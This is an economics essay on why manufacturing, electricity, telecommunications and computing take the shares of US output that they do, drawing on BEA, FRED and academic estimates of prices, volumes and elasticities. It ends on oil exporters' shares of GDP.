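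Britain was the first country to industrialise, and its industry produced twelve times as much in 1851 as in 1700. Industry's share of workers rose from 35 to 46 percent over that period, but its share of output slipped from 39.7 to 38.4 percent, because industrial products became about 40 percent cheaper compared with everything else.

Output shares for later decades cover manufacturing alone. US manufacturing reached about 28 percent of GDP in 1953. *Structural Change in the Global Economy* (Kato, Suzuki and Takahashi, 2024) plots manufacturing's share in the United States, Germany, Japan and China from 1965 to 2014, and all four stay below roughly 35 percent. The American and German shares were already declining in the 1960s. Japan's and China's declined later, and World Bank figures put China's recent high at about 32 percent, in 2006. In South Korea, industry's share was rising until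 the early 1990s, according to García-Santana and colleagues.

On average, industry's share clearly rises and then falls as income grows, but this pattern is a poor guide to any one country. Sposi (2015), in *Evolving Comparative Advantage, Sectoral Linkages, and Structural Change*, compared sector shares with income per person in 108 countries between 1970 and 2011. Income accounted for 76 percent of the variation in agriculture's share, 51 percent in services' and only 24 percent in industry's. Countries at the same income level can have very different industrial shares, so the average curve doesn't show where the next country's share will peak.

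### Why industry's share rose

Rising incomes raise the share of manufactures at first, because people who can afford enough food start buying clothes, furniture and household goods. In household surveys, Alder and colleagues find that the share of spending on manufactures rises with income among poor households and falls with income among rich ones.

Investment matters at least as much. García-Santana and colleagues found little sign that industry's share rises and falls within consumption or within investment. The rise and fall appears mostly in total output, as the investment rate climbs and then drops back.

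They then estimated how much investment contributed to rises and falls in industry's share in particular countries. The rises include South Korea, Malaysia and Thailand until the early 1990s, Japan and Taiwan until the early 1970s, and China and India from the early 1950s. Industry's share grew by 18.6 points on average in these cases, and higher investment accounted for half of the growth. The falls include Japan, Germany, Sweden and Finland from the early 1970s. The average decline was 9.5 points, and lower investment accounted for two thirds of it.

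These figures probably overstate investment's effect on factories. García-Santana and colleagues count construction as industry, and buildings are a large part of investment. When a country builds fewer apartment blocks, its "industry" shrinks even if its factories produce as much as before. Their 48-country average is also a better guide than the selected episodes, which cover only countries where investment changed a great deal.

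Exports were the other source of growth, especially in Asia. Factories in a small, open country can sell much more abroad when they become more productive. In a large rich country, most customers are at home, and when productivity growth lowers prices, they don't buy enough extra to make up for the drop. In Sposi's model, which covers both kinds of country, the same productivity growth expanded industry in emerging Asia and shrank it in advanced economies.

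Sposi finds that service businesses in emerging Asia, such as hotels and bus companies, buy more from factories and builders for every dollar they earn than those in rich countries do, so growth in services raised demand for industrial goods. Income effects were also strong in emerging Asia and almost absent in advanced economies, where few people were still moving out of farming.

### Falling prices, and how much computers matter

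Chien and Morris of the St. Louis Fed found that US manufacturing's share of GDP has barely changed since the 1940s at constant prices, but fell from 28.1 percent in 1953 to 12 percent in 2015 at current prices. If manufacturing volume kept pace with GDP, the whole fall at current prices must come from relative prices, and factory goods would have become about 57 percent cheaper compared with other output, or 1.4 percent a year.

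Americans didn't buy enough extra factory goods to make up for their lower prices, because goods and services are complements and rising incomes moved spending towards services. Iscan (2010), in *How Much Can Engel's Law and Baumol's Disease Explain...?*, estimated that rising incomes and slow productivity growth in services together explain about two thirds of the movement of American workers into services during the twentieth century. Other causes, such as trade and investment, must account for the rest.

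Economists disagree about what manufacturing's flat constant-price share means, because much of the flatness comes from one industry. Computer and electronics makers supplied about a tenth of US manufacturing's value added in 2024, and their volume had grown about 10 percent a year since 1997. That adds about 1 percentage point a year to manufacturing's volume growth. GDP grew 2.4 percent a year over the same period, so the rest of manufacturing needed to grow only about 1.5 percent a year for the sector to keep its constant-price share. At that pace, those other industries would have lost about a fifth of their constant-price share by 2024, even though the sector's share stayed flat.

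Susan Houseman, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, a labour research centre, has argued that total manufacturing output gives a misleading picture of American factories. Statisticians record a faster chip as more output, even if the plant ships the same number of chips and employs fewer people. But a faster chip is worth more to the people who use it, and leaving out the most successful industry makes any sector look weaker. This disagreement about the health of American manufacturing doesn't affect the sector's share of output at current prices, which fell by more than half even with computers included.

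### Lower and earlier peaks

In 2016 the economist Dani Rodrik argued that in countries that industrialise late, manufacturing's share peaks at a lower level and at a lower income than it did in the early industrialisers. He called this "premature deindustrialization". It hit Latin America hard, while Asian countries that export manufactures mostly escaped it.

Among the three countries in Broadberry's table, those that industrialized later did not always have a lower peak share of workers in industry. The United States and Germany were both less industrial than Britain in 1870. American industry's share of workers peaked about 13 points below Britain's, while Germany's peaked slightly above it.

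More recent work agrees that developing countries now turn towards services earlier. Kato and colleagues report that Sposi and his co-authors also found in 2021 that countries' manufacturing shares have been moving further apart. That suggests some of the lower peaks in manufacturing's share result from manufacturers' success in other countries. If a few exporters make a larger share of the world's factory goods, the remaining countries will make a smaller share, whatever their income.

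Trade also spreads falling prices from one country to another. Suppose world prices of factory goods fall by 2 percent a year relative to other prices because factories in exporting countries keep improving. A country whose own factories improve more slowly still gets the cheaper goods, and its factories have to match the price or close. Its manufacturing share falls as if its factories had become very productive, but without the productivity gain. That could explain why Latin America lost manufacturing while Asian exporters kept it.

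Trade may not fully explain early deindustrialisation, whose causes are less settled than the pattern itself. Openness to trade seems to have only a small effect on sector shares in most countries, and the large fixed costs of setting up a formal factory could also stop firms in poor countries from growing.

### Trade or productivity?

Kato and colleagues make the strongest claim for trade as a cause. They built a model of 24 countries from 1965 to 2014, then ran it again with China's productivity and trade costs frozen at their 1999 levels. In the second run, manufacturing's share in 2005 was about 7 percentage points higher in the United States and 2 points higher in Germany. Japan's was about 2 points lower, perhaps because its manufacturers benefited from cheap Chinese parts. They conclude that trade with China explains virtually all of the decline in American manufacturing's share since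 2000.

The American figure is hard to believe because US manufacturing's actual share fell by only about 2 points between 2000 and 2005. If China's effect was 7 points, the share would have risen by about 5 points without it, after half a century of decline. Still, the direction of the effect agrees with other research. Kato and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese import competition cost the United States between 2.0 and 2.4 million jobs from 1999 to 2011.

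Other models point to productivity. Sposi reports that a 2014 study by Świecki compared four possible causes across many countries (uneven productivity growth, income effects, trade, and barriers between labour markets) and found that uneven productivity growth mattered most. Kato and colleagues object that Świecki left capital out of his model, so what looks like productivity growth may partly be investment in machines. The objection is fair, but their own model shows how much the answer can depend on a model's design.

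Trade with China could have sped up the decline in American industry's share of workers after 2000, but it can't have started it. That share fell by 16 percentage points between 1950 and 2005, and 11 of those points were lost by 1990, before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. British industry's share fell by 18 points between 1950 and 1990. German industry's share fell by 22 points between 1973 and 2005, even though Germany exported more manufactured goods than it imported.

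## Why did electricity and telecommunications stay small?

Electricity and telecommunications started from nothing in the nineteenth century, and nearly every American household and business now pays for both. The utilities sector, which supplies electricity, gas and similar services, peaked at 3.2 percent of US output. Telecommunications and broadcasting together peaked at about 3 percent. Both shares have since fallen by roughly half. Falling prices are only part of the explanation, because electricity's share rose during the decades when its price fell fastest.

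### The size of the two sectors

The table uses BEA's industry accounts. BEA regrouped its industries in the early 2000s, so the last three rows aren't exactly comparable with the earlier ones.

| Share of US GDP | Electricity, gas and similar services | Telecommunications and broadcasting |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| 1959 | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| 1967 | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| 1977 | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| 1983 | 3.2% | 2.8% |
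| 1994 | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| 2005 | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| 2010 | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| 2024 | 1.5–1.6% | 1.7% |

The figures for 1959 to 1994 come from BEA's *Gross Product by Industry, 1977-94* (1996), and the later ones come from FRED's series for utilities and its dollar figures for telecommunications and broadcasting. The older utilities category included waste collection, which added about 0.3 points in 1987. That explains perhaps a quarter of the drop between 1994 and 2005.

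Electricity is only part of the first column. In the detailed BEA accounts on DBnomics, electric power ranges from 1.2 to 1.7 percent of GDP, and gas, water and sewage add another 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points.

Electricity sales are larger than electricity's value added, mainly because power companies buy fuel. Americans spent $366 billion on electricity in 2010, or 2.4 percent of GDP, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Consumer Expenditure Estimates for Energy by Source, 1970-2010*. About a quarter of that paid for fuel. In 1982, after the oil shocks, fuel's share of spending on electricity was a third.

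Telecom revenue overstates the sector's size because phone companies pay each other. When a long-distance company paid a local one to complete a call, both counted the money as revenue.

### Electricity's price, quantity and sales since 1902

Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station in New York began selling electricity in 1882, for lighting. Other early stations also sold light, and most ran only in the evening. In 1902 lighting still brought in 85 percent of power companies' revenue from customers and motors 12 percent, according to the government censuses used in Gould's *Electric Light and Power* (1946). Many customers had no meter and paid a flat rate.

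The table below combines Gould's figures with later ones from the Energy Information Administration. A kilowatt-hour (kWh) runs a small electric heater for about an hour. Prices in 2024 money are adjusted for consumer price inflation.

| | Quantity (billion kWh) | Price (cents per kWh) | Price in 2024 money (cents) | Sales | Sales relative to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1902 | 2.5 | 3.4 | about 120 | $84 million | 0.4% |
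| 1917 | 25 | 2.0 | 48 | $502 million | 0.8% |
| 1937 | 101 | 2.2 | 47 | $2.2 billion | 2.3% |
| 1970 | 1,400 | 1.7 | 14 | $23 billion | 2.2% |
| 1982 | 2,100 | 6.1 | 20 | $127 billion | 3.8% |
| 2010 | 3,800 | 9.7 | 14 | $366 billion | 2.4% |
| 2024 | 4,000 | 12.9 | 13 | about $510 billion | 1.8% |

The first two rows divide revenue by electricity generated, some of which never reached a customer, so they understate the early price a little.

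Between 1902 and 1917 the price of electricity fell by about 60 percent after inflation, or 6 percent a year. Power Magazine cites the same rate from *The Economist* for 1890 to 1920. Power companies sold ten times as much electricity in 1917 as in 1902, and their revenue doubled relative to GDP. If the falling price had been the only cause of this growth, the elasticity of substitution (σ) would have been about 1.8, far above the estimates for broad sectors. The true value was probably lower, because the companies were also running wires to places that had never had electricity.

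From 1917 to 1937 the average price of electricity hardly changed after inflation, yet sales nearly tripled relative to GDP, mostly because of new customers and new uses. About a third of American homes had electricity in 1920, and two thirds had it by 1930. According to Gould, households paid 4.3 cents per kWh in 1937, while large commercial and industrial users paid 1.1 cents. The large users bought over half of the electricity but provided only 28 percent of the revenue.

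The price fell by another 70 percent between 1937 and 1970. Even in the 1960s, when most things were getting more expensive, the average price fell from 1.69 cents in 1960 to 1.54 cents in 1969, according to *Average Annual Prices for Electricity Sold, 1960-2000*. Americans used about fourteen times as much electricity in 1970 as in 1937, but spent the same share of GDP on it in both years.

The years since 1970 give the clearest evidence that demand for electricity was limited. Electricity cost about the same in 2024 as in 1970 compared with other consumer prices, and about a fifth more compared with the prices of everything the economy produces. The economy grew more than fourfold over that period, but electricity use didn't quite triple. Electricity sales fell from 2.2 to 1.8 percent of GDP even though electricity had not become cheaper relative to other prices.

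The gap has been wider since 2010, with electricity use up about 6 percent and the economy up nearly 40 percent. People want light and cold food, and they can now get both with less power. An LED bulb uses about a sixth as much electricity as the filament bulb it replaces. Production has also moved towards services, which use less power than steelworks.

Value added by utilities followed a similar path. Utilities accounted for 1.4 percent of GDP in 1947, according to BEA estimates published in the *Survey of Current Business* (2005), which use the newer industry grouping.

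| Growth per year | Utilities' volume | GDP volume | Utilities' prices | GDP prices | Utilities' share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–57 | 9.3% | 3.9% | 1.1% | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| 1957–67 | 6.0% | 4.2% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 1967–77 | 4.6% | 3.1% | 5.6% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| 1977–87 | 1.9% | 3.1% | 8.3% | 5.5% | 2.6% |

In the first decade, volume grew so fast that the share rose even though relative prices fell. In the final decade, utilities' volume grew more slowly than GDP, and the share rose only because their prices rose faster than other prices. This happens when buyers cut back little as prices rise. The share fell after the price spike passed.

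Electricity also takes a small share of U.S. household budgets. It made up 1.28 percent of consumer spending in 2021, which *Public Utilities Fortnightly* reports as the lowest figure since the series began in 1959, and still only 1.33 percent in the second quarter of 2024. Nearly 126.5 million of the country's 132.7 million occupied homes paid for electricity in 2024, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*, so almost the only homes left to connect are newly built ones.

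Richer countries also tend to spend a smaller part of their income on electricity, according to Stochastic Trend's *The electricity cost share* (2016), which compared the value of electricity with GDP in 130 countries in 2013. Exceptions include low-income Ethiopia, where the share is very low because people use little electricity, and high-income Kuwait, where it is low because the government subsidises the price down to 0.7 US cents per kWh.

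### Where the gains from electric power went

Electric power changed factories much more than the power companies' revenue would suggest. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used the history of factory electrification to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899, and they took roughly another two decades to reach half.

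A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long iron shafts along the ceilings. Belts ran from the shafts down to each machine. All the shafts had to turn even if only one machine was working. Owners built factories with several storeys to keep the shafts short, and placed machines where the shafts could reach them.

The first electric factories kept the layout of steam factories. Their owners saved some fuel by replacing the steam engine with one big motor or with a motor for each group of machines. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor. A factory could then be a single-storey building with a light roof, with machines arranged in the order of the work and cranes moving materials overhead. Workers could stop one machine for repairs without stopping the rest. But few owners would tear down a steam factory that still worked, so most waited until they needed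 a new building.

Productivity in American manufacturing grew about 5 percentage points a year faster in 1919–29 than in 1909–19. David found that the spread of electric motors could account statistically for about half of this increase. Gould's revenue figures fit David's timing. Motors brought in 12 percent of power companies' revenue in 1902 and 35 percent in 1917, so the shift to motors was well under way by then but far from finished. These figures leave out the electricity that many factories generated themselves.

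Later research mostly supports David on the timing, but less firmly on the size of the effect. He and Gavin Wright later showed that the gains of the 1920s were spread across nearly all manufacturing industries, as expected from a technology any factory could use. They also noted that wages had risen sharply after immigration fell, which gave owners another reason to reorganise. In *A Great Leap Forward* (2011), Alexander Field agrees that electric power drove the surge of the 1920s, but he also finds fast progress across the economy in the 1930s, when most factories had already converted. Some of what David attributed to motors may therefore have had other causes.

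Almost none of these gains went to the power companies. Suppose a furniture factory has $100,000 of value added and spends $2,000 a year on electricity. It moves into a new building with a motor on each machine, and the same workers make 30 percent more chairs. If the price of chairs doesn't change, the factory's value added rises by about $30,000. If it also uses 30 percent more electricity, the power company sells another $600. The national accounts record the factory's gain under manufacturing. When rival factories make the same change, competition lowers the price of chairs, and buyers get most of the benefit.

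In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2002), Nicholas Crafts estimated that electricity added about 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth across the US economy in the 1920s, mostly through gains in the factories that used the power. Sales of electricity were then at most about 2 percent of GDP.

Some of the benefit of electricity at home doesn't appear in GDP. A washing machine saved hours of housework every week, but national accounts leave out unpaid housework. They record the price of the machine and a few cents of electricity.

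### Telephones

Telecommunications and broadcasting together made up a steady 2.4 to 2.8 percent of GDP from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s because two changes offset each other. Dividing the dollar figures in BEA's 1996 release by GDP gives separate shares for telephones and broadcasting.

| Share of US GDP | Telephone and telegraph | Radio and television |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
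| 1967 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 1977 | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| 1982 | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| 1990 | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| 1994 | 2.1% | 0.6% |

The telephone's share of output rose while households were still getting their first phone. About 78 percent of American homes had one in 1960 and 93 percent in 1980. After that, phone companies could grow only by selling more to the same people.

The share peaked at almost the same time as the break-up of AT&T, the regulated monopoly that ran most of the country's telephone system. Under a settlement with the government, AT&T gave up its local phone companies in 1984, and rivals such as MCI competed with it for long-distance calls. AT&T had about 90 percent of long-distance revenue that year and less than half by the late 1990s, and long-distance calls became much cheaper.

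It is hard to say how much of the decline came from competition, since most homes already had a phone. But the share did not collapse after 1984, and people made many more calls as prices fell.

### The late-1990s investment boom

Telecom companies invested heavily in fibre-optic cable and other equipment in the late 1990s because they expected internet traffic to grow extremely fast. Their investment peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), which forecasts that AI investment will pass that level in 2026.

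Lum and Moyer (2001), in *Gross Domestic Product by Industry for 1998–2000*, report that the volume of communications output rose 9.2 percent a year between 1997 and 2000, compared with 4.2 percent for GDP. But communications prices fell relative to prices in the rest of the economy, and the sector's share of GDP barely changed. In FRED's data, telecommunications and broadcasting made up 2.6 percent of GDP in 1997, 2.7 percent in 2000 and 2.5 percent in 2003.

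In its peak year, the sector invested more than half as much as its value added, yet three years after the boom its share was slightly smaller than before it. Several of the builders went bankrupt, including WorldCom in 2002, but their cables carried traffic for others at low prices for years. According to the Axios article *The AI boom's historical warning*, the Bank for International Settlements lists the internet, canals and railways as booms that ended with investment falling back.

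A high investment peak is weak evidence of a large future share of output, because investment reflects what companies expect to earn, while what they actually earn depends on how much their customers spend. Several companies had built networks for the same customers, so they were competing for the same spending.

### Mobile phones and data

Mobile service began in the United States in 1983 and took most of its customers from landlines. About three quarters of American adults now live in homes with no landline. When a new product replaces an old one from the same industry, the sector's share of output rises by much less than the new product's own share.

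Traffic on American mobile networks grew more than 200-fold between 2010 and 2023, according to CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association. Over the same period, value added in telecommunications and broadcasting rose by a third, from $376 billion to $499 billion, while GDP rose by 85 percent. Phone companies mostly sell monthly plans, and competition forced them to include far more data in each plan for about the same price.

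The split between price and quantity since 2017 is below. It combines FRED's volume index for the sector with its dollar figures.

| 2017 to 2024 | Telecommunications and broadcasting | GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Value at current prices | +9% | +49% |
| Volume | +14% | +19% |
| Prices | –5% | +25% |

The sector's share of output dropped from 2.4 to 1.7 percent. Nearly all of the drop came from prices, which fell by about a quarter relative to the rest of the economy. Volume grew only a little more slowly than GDP.

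The volume figure looks small next to the growth in data. Statisticians have to decide how much more service a plan with ten times the data provides, and they don't count it as ten times as much. Official price indexes have also been slow to include new services. The US consumer price index left out mobile phones until 1998, 15 years after the service began. In *Cellular Telephone, New Products, and the CPI* (1999), the MIT economist Jerry Hausman estimated that this omission had made telecommunications prices appear to rise 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points a year faster than they did.

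Over ten years, an error of that size would make prices look 8 to 21 percent too high and real output correspondingly too low. It wouldn't change the sector's share at current prices, because the accounts already included subscribers' bills. Hausman's correction means that telecommunications' real output grew more, and its services became cheaper, than the official figures showed, which makes its flat share more striking. It also means that customers gained more than the accounts recorded.

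### How much did regulation and competition hold the shares down?

For most of the twentieth century, state commissions set electricity prices to cover a company's costs plus a permitted return. When generating power became cheaper, companies were supposed to pass the savings on to customers. An unregulated monopoly could have kept more of the savings. It could also have raised its revenue by charging more, because customers buy only a little less electricity when the price rises.

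There is little evidence that the commissions made a big difference in the early decades. In *What Can Regulators Regulate?* (1962), the economists George Stigler and Claire Friedland compared states with and without commissions and found no clear effect on electricity prices. They argued that power companies had less market power than people assumed, because customers could turn to other sources of energy. A factory, for example, could run its own generator.

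Telephone regulation had more visible effects. Regulators kept long-distance prices high to hold down the price of local service, which probably raised revenue from some customers and lowered it from others. They also delayed new products. Hausman estimated in 1997 that slow licensing of mobile service had cost American consumers tens of billions of dollars per year of delay. Regulators therefore held back spending on telecommunications in the 1970s and early 1980s, but that can't explain why the sector's share is lower today, decades after they allowed mobile service.

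By a rough calculation, doubling prices would leave electricity and telecommunications each below 4 percent of GDP. If power companies charged twice what they do now and customers used 29 percent less (a price elasticity of 0.5), electricity sales would rise from 1.8 to 2.5 percent of GDP. If customers didn't cut back at all, sales would reach 3.6 percent, a little below the 1982 level. Doubling telecom prices with no loss of customers would raise that sector's share from 1.7 to about 3.4 percent.

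Market power could therefore have added a percentage point or two to either sector's share of output, but it could not have made either as large as manufacturing. For electricity to match manufacturing at today's prices, Americans would have to buy about six times as much of it. They have found few reasons to do so, even though electricity costs about a tenth of what it did in 1902.

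## Why have computing and software stayed at a few percent?

Computers became cheaper much faster than electricity or phone calls did, but computing has never taken more than a few percent of US output. The output share of companies that make computers and chips has more than halved since 1997, as their prices fell steeply. The share of software and online services is still rising slowly, so it hasn't reached a ceiling yet.

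### What computers earn

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) charts the income that information technology earns for its owners as a share of the value added of US private business. This share has stayed between roughly 3 and 4.5 percent since the mid-1980s. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Over a slightly longer period, the number of transistors in a desktop computer grew by a factor of about 100 million, according to *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026).

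The series measures the income that companies in any sector earn from using computers. It includes a bank's income from a server it owns, but not the value added of the company that built the server.

Nobody observes this income directly, because most companies own their computers and don't pay themselves rent. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which supplies the data, estimates the rent an owner would need to charge. According to its *Total Factor Productivity Release Technical Notes*, the rent covers a normal return on the money tied up in the equipment, the wear on it, and any change in its price. Suppose a server is worth $10,000, the normal return is 8 percent, it loses 15 percent of its value to wear each year, and the price of similar servers falls 20 percent a year. The annual rent is then $800 + $1,500 + $2,000, or $4,300.

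Jones and Tonetti label their series "IT" and don't list the equipment in it. The closest BLS category, information processing equipment, includes computers and communications equipment, but also medical instruments and photocopiers. BLS lists software separately.

The level also depends on the denominator. Private business excludes government, nonprofit institutions and the housing services of owner-occupied homes, so it produces only about three quarters of GDP. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025) plots the series as a share of GDP, on an axis that runs from 2 to 3.2 percent.

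### Output shares by industry

The income that computers earn is different from the output share of the industries that produce computing. The table below uses BEA's detailed industry accounts.

| Share of US GDP | 2016 | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors and other components | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Computers and peripherals | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Communications equipment | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
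| Software publishers | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Data processing and hosting | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Other information services, including search engines | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Computer systems design, including custom programming | 1.6% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Total | 4.3% | 5.1% | 5.3% |

BEA leaves figures this detailed out of its published tables because they are much less reliable than the broader ones. Rounding could also move the total by a few tenths of a percentage point.

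Hardware makes up only 0.6 percent of US GDP, partly because Americans buy much of their hardware from factories in Asia. American firms that design chips and have them made abroad may also appear under wholesale trade, because they have no factories. The US figures therefore understate how much of the world's output goes into hardware.

### Chip prices

Chip prices fell very fast, but official statistics missed much of the decline. The official producer price index for microprocessors fell 6 percent a year between 2009 and 2013. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, built an index for desktop microprocessors that measures the price of a fixed level of performance, and it fell 42 percent a year. Over those four years, the official index fell by about a fifth and theirs by almost 90 percent.

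The official index follows the price of each chip model over time. This worked well while Intel, the dominant maker, cut the prices of old models when it released better ones. Every desktop chip that Intel introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year. Only about 20 percent of those introduced after 2009 did.

Suppose Intel sells a chip for $200 and then releases one that is 50 percent faster, also for $200, without cutting the price of the old one. No model's price has changed, so the official index stays flat, although buyers of the new chip pay a third less per unit of speed. Byrne and colleagues instead estimated how the prices of different chips vary with their scores on standard speed tests.

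The 42 percent figure has two weaknesses. It relies on Intel's posted prices, and Intel doesn't publish what its customers paid. It also depends on the choice of speed tests. When Byrne and colleagues instead used technical specifications such as clock speed (how many basic steps a chip takes per second), they found that prices after 2004 fell nearly as slowly as in the official figures. But clock speeds had stalled because faster chips overheated, while scores on the speed tests kept rising by 29 percent a year. Even without adjusting for quality, the posted price of newly introduced chips fell 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2013, so a true decline of only 6 percent a year is hard to believe.

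As with mobile phones, a better price index would not change the chip industry's share of output at current prices. It would show only that customers got more for their money.

### How large is software?

Estimates of software's share range from 0.3 to almost 10 percent of GDP, depending on what people include.

Jones and Tonetti put software at around 2 percent of GDP when they ask how much output would rise if software were infinitely cheap. Their example is the publishing industry, which was under 1.7 percent of GDP in 2021. That industry includes newspapers and books, which made up 0.2 percent of GDP that year, but leaves out custom programming, which falls under computer systems design. Software publishers and systems design together made up 3.0 percent of GDP in 2023.

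Neither industry includes in-house software, which was about 0.3 percent of GDP in 2024. That figure is too low because, as BLS explains, statisticians now classify some in-house software development as research and development. If a bank replaces its own program with a subscription from a software company, the software industry's share of output rises even though nobody has written any more software.

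BEA has also estimated the size of a much broader "digital economy". According to BEA's *New and Revised Statistics of the U.S. Digital Economy, 2005–2021* (2022), it covers hardware, software, cloud services, telecommunications, other paid digital services, and online shopping. It made up 9.6 percent of GDP in 2019, up from 7.8 percent in 2005, according to ITIF's *Digital Economy Accounted for 9.6 Percent of GDP in 2019* (2022). This is a poor measure of the computing sector, because when a family buys a sofa online instead of in a shop, the retailer's margin on the same sofa moves into the digital economy.

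Whichever definition one uses, software's share has been rising. According to FRED, the publishing industry's value added rose from $95.6 billion in 1997 (1.1 percent of GDP) to $236 billion in 2017 (1.2 percent) and $443 billion in 2024 (1.5 percent). Software publishers' share stayed at 1.2 percent from 2020 to 2023, but the share of data processing and hosting grew from 0.7 to 0.9 percent, probably in part because customers moved from installing software to renting it online.

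The growth of these industries is hard to see in the official information sector because that sector also includes telecommunications and broadcasting, which shrank. The sector's share of GDP rose only from 5.2 percent in 2016 to 5.6 percent in late 2025.

### Did prices fall faster than quantities rose?

Jones explains the falling income share by saying that computers are everywhere but "rapid price declines dominate". The table below tests this on output shares by splitting each change into price and quantity for three groups of industries. For computers, it uses the 1997 to 2024 figures given earlier. For publishing, it combines FRED's current-price figures with FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2025), which puts the industry's 1997 output at $77.8 billion in 2017 prices. For the digital economy, it uses an earlier and narrower estimate from BEA (2019), in which the sector's volume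 grew 9.9 percent a year from 1998 to 2017 while the whole economy's grew 2.3 percent.

| | Volume relative to GDP, as a multiple | Relative price, as a multiple | Output share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and electronics makers, 1997–2024 | 6.9 | 0.065 | 2.3% → 1.0% |
| Publishing, including software, 1997–2017 | 1.9 | 0.56 | 1.1% → 1.2% |
| Digital economy (narrow), 1997–2017 | 4.2 | 0.28 | 5.9% → 6.9% |

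Jones's explanation fits hardware, where the extra quantity made up for less than half of the drop in price. If prices alone had caused the change in hardware's share of output, the elasticity of substitution (σ) would be about 0.7. The true value is probably higher, because some of the decline in share came from production moving abroad. It would also be higher if the official price index missed part of the fall in prices, as it did for microprocessors. Prices can't explain the period from 2021 to 2024, when the volume of computers and electronics made in the United States fell by 4 percent, according to FRED.

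The explanation doesn't fit software. Its relative price fell by only 44 percent in twenty years, and quantity grew enough to raise software's share slightly. In the narrowly defined digital economy, relative prices fell by about 70 percent and the share still rose by a percentage point. The implied σ is about 1.1 in both cases. This figure includes the effects of rising incomes and new uses for software, so buyers' response to price alone may be weaker.

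Even for hardware, a low σ can't fully explain the share of income. The relative price of computers fell by a factor of about 15 after 1997. If σ were 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use for the tasks in their model, that drop would have cut the income that computers earn from about 4 percent of value added to 0.6 percent, but it is still 3 percent. In their model, the difference comes from automation. As machines improve, their share of income falls, but companies also give them new tasks, which raises it.

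The share may have risen in the late 1990s, when chip prices were falling fastest, because new uses for computers arrived quickly enough to make up for the lower prices. Companies were then connecting their offices to the internet and moving their records onto computers. After 2000, new uses no longer arrived quickly enough. The services that businesses got from information processing equipment grew fastest between 1995 and 2000, and their growth slowed to 4.3 percent a year in 2007–13 (BLS 2015). The evidence on how many tasks companies automated is weaker, because Jones and Tonetti got their estimates by asking an AI research tool to label lists of tasks.

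A simulation of the world economy also suggests that cheaper digital products don't have to shrink the industries that make them. Dueñas and Mandel (2026), in *Structural economic change under the digital transformation*, modelled 163 industries in 49 countries and regions. They raised productivity in digital industries and held it fixed elsewhere, so the simulation isn't a forecast. The digital industries drew workers from other sectors, and their value added grew substantially. This result partly reflects the model's assumptions about how easily buyers switch to digital products, although it held across the range of values they tried.

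### Scarce programmers

Another explanation is that software needs skilled people, who are scarce. Jones argues that scarce inputs earn high returns, and that talented people are the scarce input in an automated economy. Software does seem to improve slowly. According to Jones and Tonetti, productivity grew 1.8 percent a year between 1987 and 2017 in publishing, which includes software, and 12.8 percent in computer manufacturing. Labor's share of income probably doesn't explain the gap, since it was lower in publishing (53 percent) than in computer manufacturing (59 percent).

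A shortage of programmers can explain why software didn't become cheap the way chips did, but it explains software's small share of output poorly. When programmers are expensive, buyers pay more for each program and buy fewer programs. With σ close to one, these effects nearly cancel, so software's share of output would be about the same if programmers were plentiful. If buyers respond less to prices than that, the shortage makes software's share larger, as cost disease does for music lessons.

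The productivity figures may also be wrong. Judging how much a program has improved is much harder than measuring a chip's speed, so official prices could miss improvements in software as they did for microprocessors. Correcting for this would raise software's measured output and productivity, but not its share of output at current prices.

### Free services

People pay nothing for search engines, maps and most social media, but the accounts include what advertisers pay. If a shoe company spends $5 on search ads for each pair it sells, that $5 is part of the price of the shoes, and the search company's value added comes out of it. The accounts leave out whatever the service is worth to its users beyond that. Open-source software, which programmers share for free, is also mostly missing, except for the pay of people whose employers have them work on it.

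Charging for free services would probably not raise the share of computing and software much. If each of the 132.7 million occupied homes in the United States paid $50 a month for the services it now gets for free, the total would be about $80 billion a year, or 0.3 percent of GDP. At $200 a month, which is more than many families pay for electricity, it would be 1.1 percent, and some of that money would replace advertising revenue that the accounts already include.

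## Which activities have taken much larger shares?

Some activities have taken a much larger share of an economy than electricity, telecommunications or computing. Oil has made up almost half of Saudi Arabia's GDP. Military spending took more than half of national income in several countries during the Second World War. The United States now spends 18 percent of its GDP on health care. Rich countries' spending on energy jumped during the oil shocks of the 1970s, then fell back.

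Only the oil figure is a share of output. The others measure spending, which also pays for imports and the work of other industries, but they still show how much of its income a country can devote to one purpose.

### Oil exporters

The World Economic Forum's *Which economies are most reliant on oil?* (2016) put the petroleum sector at roughly 45 percent of Saudi GDP and 90 percent of export earnings. In 2024, oil made up 24 percent of the combined GDP of Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Oman and Bahrain, according to *Gulf oil sector contributes $561bn to regional economy in 2024, report says*, from Qatar's state news agency, QNA.

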